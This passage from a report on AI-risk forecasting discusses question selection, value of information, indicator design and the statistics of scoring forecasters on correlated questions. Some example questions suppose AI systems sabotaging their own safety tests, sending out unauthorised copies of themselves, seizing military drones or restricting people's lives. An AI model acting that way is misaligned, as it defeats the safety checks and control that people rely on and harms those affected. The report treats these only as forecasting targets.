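value of information = P(c) × D(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U if not c), P(U))

D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D(q, p) is the gain in logarithmic score that a forecaster would expect from changing their forecast from p to q, if q is correct. The formula averages this gain over the two possible answers. Dividing the result by the entropy of U gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer is expected to remove.

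The saving from a joint market, discussed earlier, is the value of information multiplied by b. In the example of an AI incident and a model's suspension, the joint market saved about $18 at b = $100, so the value of information was about 0.18. Learning whether the incident had happened would therefore remove about 55% of the uncertainty about the suspension.

The table applies the formula to three questions with invented probabilities. The last column assumes that the regulator could require a $100 million safeguard that would certainly prevent the disaster. She should require it only if she thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%.

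| Question | Chance of Yes | Chance of disaster after Yes / No | Uncertainty removed | Expected saving for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI company be worth over $2 trillion? | 50% | 6% / 4% | 0.5% | $0 |
| Will a developer shut down a model for sabotaging its own safety tests? | 10% | 20% / 3.3% | 8.5% | $10 million |
| Will an AI system take control of a country's military drones? | 0.1% | 60% / 4.9% | 0.6% | $500,000 |

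The first question would get the most headlines, and its outcome is as uncertain as possible. But neither answer would move the regulator's estimate above 10%, so her decision would stay the same. The obscure question about sabotage removes 16 times as much uncertainty and might change her decision. A Yes answer to the military question would alarm her most, but it is very unlikely.

As with warning signs for extinction, a market can supply the 10% chance of sabotage, but the regulator herself has to estimate the 20% chance that disaster follows. She also needs the answer while she can still act on it.

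### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues tried to find questions of this kind about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee then assumed that the most useful of these events had happened and did the same for later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the final probability changes if an event does or doesn't happen.

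The interviewees only had to supply ideas, which a separate team turned into 75 precise questions. The team also adjusted thresholds that made one answer too unlikely. To encourage good ideas, the researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick ratings, along with some from colleagues standing in for experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating the chance of a Yes and how a Yes would change their forecast of extinction. In the end, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold.

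| Question | Where it came from | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people by 2050, and experts think the response hasn't reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
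| OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test set out in a well-known bet by 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| A language model's performance at chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were on average 11 times as informative, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

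The ratio is less impressive than it looks because most of the interview questions had already been selected for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions because many people had forecast on them. Comparing the interview questions with the most informative of the 265 platform questions in the study's collection would have been a harder test. Metaculus and Manifold users also aren't trying to write questions about extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge.

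One person's answers can also dominate such small samples. The 2030 question about AI systems restricting people's lives averaged 3.55%, but would have averaged about 0.5% without one superforecaster, whose answers gave it 25%. That forecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but that it would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. He or she may have noticed something important that the others missed, but eight people are too few to tell.

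The best question also depends on whose mind it is meant to change. A separate group of worried experts, who put extinction at 17% on average, thought the most informative question was whether there would be no aligned AGI by 2070. Their answers gave that question 14.7%, while the answers of the superforecasters, who put extinction at about 0.25%, gave it 0.37%. A foundation that wants to persuade sceptics should therefore pay for different questions from one that wants to refine the views of people already worried.

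The experts rated questions about 2050 to 2070 as far more informative than those about 2030, at 5.9% on average compared with 0.63%, but traders and forecasters have the least reason to work on questions that resolve so late. Even the most informative question on the superforecasters' list would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty.

All these numbers are people's predictions of how they will react later. Someone who says an AI disaster would multiply her estimated probability of extinction by 20 might decide, after living through one, that governments had responded well. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether the forecasters update as they expected. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions based on the study, opened in August 2024. It includes the four most informative indicators and a pair of conditional forecasts for each.

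### From scenarios to indicators

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started from scenarios instead of one final outcome in its forecasting project, Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains the project's method and describes three imagined versions of 2025, which differ in whether tensions between the US and China had increased and whether the American AI industry had boomed.

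They then broke each scenario into "predictors", trends that would show the world moving towards it, such as rising US–China tensions or more military spending on AI research. Because nobody can observe tension directly, each predictor needed "metrics" that people could forecast. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* recommends several metrics for each predictor, since no single one captures it fully, and forecasts that cover the next three to 18 months. For tensions, Page and colleagues used US–China trade, visas for Chinese workers with exceptional skills, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

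Foretell's forecasters, mostly graduate students, saw past values of each metric and predicted future ones. The researchers also projected the old trend forward by formula. They then calculated

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / size of the projection's 95% confidence interval

For example, the crowd expected $505 billion of US–China trade in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. This division makes a surprise count for less if the metric has always been erratic. The departures for the four tension metrics, where a positive number means more tension, were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and their average was 0.6. The average rises to 0.8 if trade gets half of the weight and the flights get only a tenth.

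The crowd's forecasts made the scenario in which tensions eased look less likely. Page and colleagues did not give each scenario its own score, because errors in choosing and weighting the metrics would have accumulated. That seems wise, since the pandemic had closed borders in 2020 and a fall in visas might have had little to do with tensions.

This method gives an analyst some evidence within a year or so about a question that might otherwise take ten years to answer. For example, she could track whether AI companies are becoming more secretive by asking how many days they will take to disclose incidents and what share of new models will come with a safety report. But a projection needs a reasonably long history of data, which many measures of AI safety don't have.

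Trend departure can also miss a danger that grows as expected. If AI systems' hacking ability has doubled every few months and the crowd expects that to continue, the departure is zero, and an analyst who looks only for surprises would see nothing to worry about.

CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* examined the first 16 metric questions to resolve and found early signs that the crowd could identify when a trend would break. Sixteen questions can't establish much, particularly if the pandemic affected many of them. CSET says Foretell became part of INFER in January 2022, and RAND's forecasting platform later succeeded INFER. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, later used a similar starting point. They wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked professional forecasters and experts which policies would most reduce the danger.

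### Important questions that nobody can settle

Methods for choosing questions can only use questions that someone can resolve. The "Long list of AI questions", which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, shows how much this leaves out. The list appeared on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website as *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023). It gives each question one to three stars for importance and labels the three-star questions by how someone could use them.

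The first 15 three-star questions are all about how fast AI will progress. The list marks seven of them as possibly unresolvable or too difficult to resolve. These include how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power is to send out unauthorised copies of itself, and how long it will take to go from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%. Two others are about how much the American and Chinese governments will spend on training AI.

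Only five of the 15 are labeled as suitable for a forecasting tournament, and three of those would resolve according to the best estimate of a council that did not yet exist. One of the other two asks how much computing power a dollar will buy on Nvidia's latest chip. That question is easy to settle and its answer would be useful, but it is only distantly related to the question about models copying themselves.

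The count depends partly on judgment, since the authors describe the boundary between resolvable and unresolvable questions as fairly arbitrary. They still see value in unresolvable questions, and recommend paying researchers for rough estimates or longer studies and asking experienced forecasters for probabilities that nobody will score.

Some questions can't be settled reliably because nobody collects the necessary data. One question on the list is when at least 15% of new US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI, but nobody counts such patents. A foundation with $50,000 might do more for forecasting by paying for that count than by subsidising a market on the question.

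### Thousands of questions or twenty

A good reason to ask thousands of questions is that nobody knows in advance which will matter. An analyst who picks 20 questions in January may find in June that she hadn't thought of the important event. If a machine-written question already covered it, she at least has a record of what forecasters expected. Machine-written questions may also be less tied to the favourite worries of a few experts.

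Asking more questions leaves less attention for each one. If 1,000 people each make ten forecasts a week, 20 questions would get 500 forecasts each, while 10,000 would get one each. AI forecasters don't have the same limit, but at $8 per forecast, monthly forecasts on 10,000 questions cost $960,000 a year. Doing the same for 20 questions costs $1,920, which leaves plenty of money for a few human experts. Somebody also has to read the results. An official with an hour a week could properly consider 20 changes in probability, but she would need a summary of 10,000, and the person writing it would decide which questions she saw.

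Questions also need upkeep after they open, because a benchmark may change, a source may move behind a paywall, or an agency may split in two. Someone then has to rule on how the question applies. If this happens to 2% of 10,000 questions each month and each ruling takes half an hour, the rulings take 100 hours a month. Leaving them until the deadline saves time at first, but forecasters may then spend months guessing how someone will rule.

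Duplicate questions are harder to remove than they seem. McCaslin and colleagues ignored Manifold questions with fewer than 50 traders because many were duplicates or poor quality. Bosse and colleagues found no duplicates when they compared 15 random pairs from each topic. But even if 100 of the largest topic's 56,616 possible pairs were duplicates, a sample of 15 would have only about a 3% chance of including one. Questions with different wordings can also be about the same event. For example, Bosse and colleagues' questions include whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket will make a second orbital flight and whether it will launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission, which was the payload on that flight.

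A small set of questions can also fail. Experts may share a blind spot, and each interview takes an hour before anyone starts wording the questions. The experts in the conditional-trees study were happy to suggest questions but much less keen to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues also suspect that their complicated questions are less fun to forecast. If so, good questions might get poor forecasts.

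The two approaches can be combined. A machine could write thousands of questions from AI-related texts, and people could spend a minute rating each one, as the superforecasters did. With 1,499 questions, this would take each rater about 25 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each of the best 50 would take another 17 hours. Language models could do the first round more cheaply, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using them for parts of the process.

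However, their own results show a risk in quick screening. The colleagues who stood in for experts predicted the experts' ratings badly. One 2030 question, chosen at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings, came second when experts rated it. Any automatic screen should let through a few rejected questions at random so that its users can check what it discards.

The case for writing thousands of questions is weakest when the forecasts are meant to inform policymakers. McCaslin and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers take forecasts to policymakers, ask whether they helped, and write new questions in response. Researchers could do this with 20 questions but hardly with 10,000. Before paying for a question, a sponsor could ask an official what she would do differently if the forecast were 30% rather than 5%. If she can't say, the question probably shouldn't be among the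 20 discussed with policymakers, though it may still help to test forecasters, which takes far more than 20 questions.

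## What many correlated questions show about forecasting skill

Testing forecasters takes many questions because a single outcome is very weak evidence about a probability. If a forecaster gives an AI bill a 70% chance of passing and Congress rejects it, she may still have been right, since events with a 70% chance do not happen three times in ten. Bosse and colleagues point out that the correct answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but researchers see only whether the event happened.

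Scoring rules don't remove this luck. Suppose every question in a set has a true chance of 50%, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.09 when the answer is Yes and worse by 0.11 when it is No. On average, the first forecaster, who is more accurate, loses on half the questions and leads by only 0.01 per question (own calculation, like the other worked figures below unless a source is named).

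### How many questions a comparison needs

The difference between these two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. The average difference over N independent questions has a standard deviation of 0.1/√N, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side. For a measured lead of 0.01 to just exclude zero, the number of questions has to be

N = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

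Even 384 questions would often be too few, because the measured lead will by chance be smaller than 0.01 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. A researcher needs about 785 questions to detect the difference four times out of five. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that it takes over 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

Most comparisons use far fewer questions. A typical Metaculus tournament has about 50. According to Metaculus, the developers of the bot AIA Forecaster tested it on 64 live markets and acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a perfect forecaster and a noisy one, and found that a test with 100 questions could miss the difference between them more than half the time.

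Skill at forecasting rare events is even harder to measure. It takes about 1,500 questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 1% from one who says 2%, and only about 15 of them would resolve Yes. Skill at rare events also barely affects an average score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a set of 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but lowers their score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and ranks higher, even though an analyst worried about AI catastrophes would prefer the first.

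### The effective number of questions

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. When one cause drives many questions, a forecaster can gain or lose on all of them at once. Let σ² be the variance of the score difference on one question, and ρ the average pairwise correlation between the score differences. The variance formula used earlier for a sponsor's losses applies here too, and dividing it by N² gives the variance of the average difference:

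σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average over n independent questions has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions, in the same form as the effective number of AI forecasters:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The limit is again 1/ρ, however many questions the organisers add.

| Correlation of score differences | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | Upper limit |
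|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 19.96 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Detecting a lead of 0.01 requires 384 effective questions, which no number of actual questions can provide if ρ is above about 0.0026. With 1,000 questions, a forecaster would need a lead of about 0.044 for the interval to exclude zero if ρ is 0.05, compared with 0.006 if the questions are independent.

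When researchers compare two forecasters, what matters is the correlation between their score differences on different questions, which can be much weaker than the correlation between outcomes. Suppose that Yes means fast AI progress on every question and that the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3. If the first forecaster expects faster progress than the second and so gives a higher probability every time, the differences in their Brier scores also have a correlation of about 0.3. If the first forecaster instead gives higher probabilities on half the questions and lower ones, by similar amounts, on the rest, her gains and losses mostly offset each other, and the average correlation is close to zero. Correlation is therefore the biggest problem when researchers want to know whether people who expect rapid AI progress forecast better than people who don't.

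The bot team scored −1.25 against Metaculus's professionals, with an interval of 3.62 points on either side. If the score differences on those 99 questions had a correlation of 0.02 that the interval didn't already allow for, the questions would be worth about 33 independent ones, and the half-width would grow to about 6.2. The interval would then run from −7.5 to 5.0, so either side could have a sizeable lead. The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025, which Metaculus measured on 93 questions, was much larger. After the same adjustment, the top of that interval would rise from −11.4 to about −5.5, which is still below zero.

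ForecastBench has thousands of questions, but many are closely related. In a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts, and many were about whether fighting would increase in a particular region. One war could affect the answers to hundreds of them. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the rankings depend on which questions have resolved so far.

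### Shared errors on AI questions

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

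A commenter pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. Progress was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, though it still matched the experts' forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a longer record, with 169 participants and 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI scores on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Across all subjects, however, they were about as accurate as experts, according to the institute's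 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The three benchmark errors probably share a cause, like the errors on revenue and FrontierMath described earlier. Even three unrelated forecasts would all miss on the same side a quarter of the time by chance. The experts may have been closer because they understood AI better, or just because they expected more progress and those three years happened to bring a lot of it. Another hundred benchmark questions from the same years would do little to show which explanation is right.

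The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews the previous year's survey and finds that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. Underestimating AI's importance would not explain the last error.

The timing of resolutions can also exaggerate the pattern, because a question with a deadline can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of 100 such questions, each with a 20% chance of Yes spread evenly over ten years. After a year, about two have resolved, both Yes, and someone who said 50% on everything has a better score than someone who correctly said 20%. Similarly, the expert panel's forecasts for 2030 can already look too low, but it will take years to show that any were too high.

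The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel has also forecast METR's time horizon. METR's 16-hour limit may make those forecasts hard to score.

### Why bold bets win tournaments

A forecaster who wants to win a tournament has reason to exploit these shared causes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) begins with a contest on one event. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and knows that her rival will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% raises that to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

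Exaggerating probabilities usually fails when a contest has many independent questions. If 100 unrelated questions each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes, a forecaster who says 80% on all of them beats one who says 50% only if at least 66 resolve Yes, which happens in about one in a thousand contests.

The odds change if the questions share a cause. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each question has an 80% chance of Yes if it is fast and 20% if it is slow. The honest forecast for each question is still 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% throughout scores about 0.16 if progress is fast and 0.52 if it is slow. Her average is worse, at 0.34, but she beats every honest forecaster half the time. Against 99 honest rivals, she would finish first half the time, and the 99 would share first place the other half.

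Some contestants choose their answers to maximise their chance of winning. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted doing this, according to Paleka and colleagues. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict US college basketball games, modelled what his competitors were likely to submit and searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

A bot can benefit from correlated questions without its developer intending it. When hundreds of bots enter a tournament, some will lean towards fast AI progress and others towards slow progress, and a lean that matches events will help a bot reach the top. Paleka and colleagues warn that the winner will therefore probably look more skilled than it is. They think it is unclear whether current language models make consistently bold bets, because the models' answers to related questions often contradict one another.

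Metaculus divides prizes in proportion to squared scores, which creates a milder version of this incentive. Squaring makes one very high total worth more than two moderately good ones, so a forecaster can gain by making her total less predictable.

### What an honest competition needs

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their solution, called ELF, awards the prize by lottery. For one event and n forecasters, with each score equal to 1 minus the Brier score,

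chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. With several events, ELF averages her chances across them. Honesty remains the best strategy no matter how strongly the events are correlated.

The drawback is that a more accurate forecaster gains only a small advantage. If an event's true chance is 80%, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 60%, the first has a 52% chance of winning. Her chance is still 52% after 1,000 such events. With 50 forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 4%.

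A second design, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Its chance of choosing the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but only if the outcomes are independent. Honesty is the best strategy only if forecasters believe that information about one event has no bearing on the others. AI questions often fail both conditions. Even with independent events, I-ELF would need about 1,700 questions to give the better forecaster in this example a 95% chance of winning, compared with about 43 for simply adding up honest Brier scores.

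Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has used ELF or a later truthful alternative, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. Their own method avoids randomness by comparing each forecaster with the most accurate combination of the other forecasts instead of with the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of, say, 4%. On real forecasting data, this method predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scoring did.

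The method seems less suitable for AI questions because it assumes that questions are independent and that forecasters make independent errors. If nearly everyone underestimates AI progress, the combined forecast will probably be too low, and the few people who were right could lose points for disagreeing with it.

### Counting causes

The cheapest remedy is to give related questions less weight. Metaculus proposed this in 2024, using the example of 15 questions about which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the virus spread, many would resolve Yes together. For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed several thresholds, Metaculus gives each a weight of

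log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three such questions count as 1.5 questions in total, and 15 would count as 3.75. A repeated question gets half the usual weight the second time and one-third the third time. The weights also widen the confidence interval, which is calculated from the total weight instead of the number of questions.

Giving correlated questions less weight can change a ranking considerably. In Metaculus's example, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted for less. Another fell from 18th to 36th despite answering over 100 questions. The method requires little beyond staff time, but the weights depend partly on judgement, and Metaculus acknowledges that they don't capture every correlation. For example, a benchmark question and a revenue question might each get full weight even though faster AI progress would affect both.

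A stricter approach is to group questions by cause before calculating the interval. The researcher adds up the score differences within each group and treats the totals as the data. If 200 questions fall into ten groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within groups and none between them, they provide about as much information as 30 independent questions, and the interval is three times as wide as one that ignores the groups. The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the scores, since a different grouping could change which forecaster appears significantly better.

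Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in all 10,000 random resamples of the machine-written questions from Bosse and colleagues. If the resampling drew questions one at a time, as is usual, it treated the 121 questions about Gaza diplomacy as separate pieces of evidence. Drawing whole topics would better test whether Gemini's lead depended on how a few stories turned out.

Organisers can also reduce the problem at the start by choosing more varied questions. Spreading the 200 questions over 40 causes instead of ten would make them worth about 91 independent ones. But the organisers would have to find 30 more causes, and many may have little to do with AI. A forecaster's record on hurricanes is only indirect evidence of how well she can forecast AI laws.

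Spreading questions over time helps when a single cause, such as the overall pace of progress, affects every AI question. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, with new forecasting dates as well as new deadlines, so that a lucky guess about one election can't help in every round. This takes years with human forecasters and may be impossible to do live with AI forecasters, because developers will have replaced the system before the third or fourth round. Testing the system on past periods is faster, but it may already have had access to the outcomes.

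Organisers could also ask for joint forecasts. In the example of fast and slow progress, a forecaster would state the chance of fast progress and her probability for each question in each case. For 100 questions, she would give 201 numbers instead of 100. The organisers would then apply the logarithmic score to the probability she gave to the whole combination of correct answers.

This makes the bold bet much less attractive. A forecaster who assumed fast progress now beats an honest joint forecaster by only about 0.7 points if she is right, compared with about 19 when the organisers score each question separately. If she is wrong, she loses by about 82 points instead of 64. She would still win a winner-take-all prize half the time, so the organisers would also need to base payments on scores. Because all 100 answers depend on one cause, the contest still tests only once whether a forecaster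 can predict the pace of AI progress.
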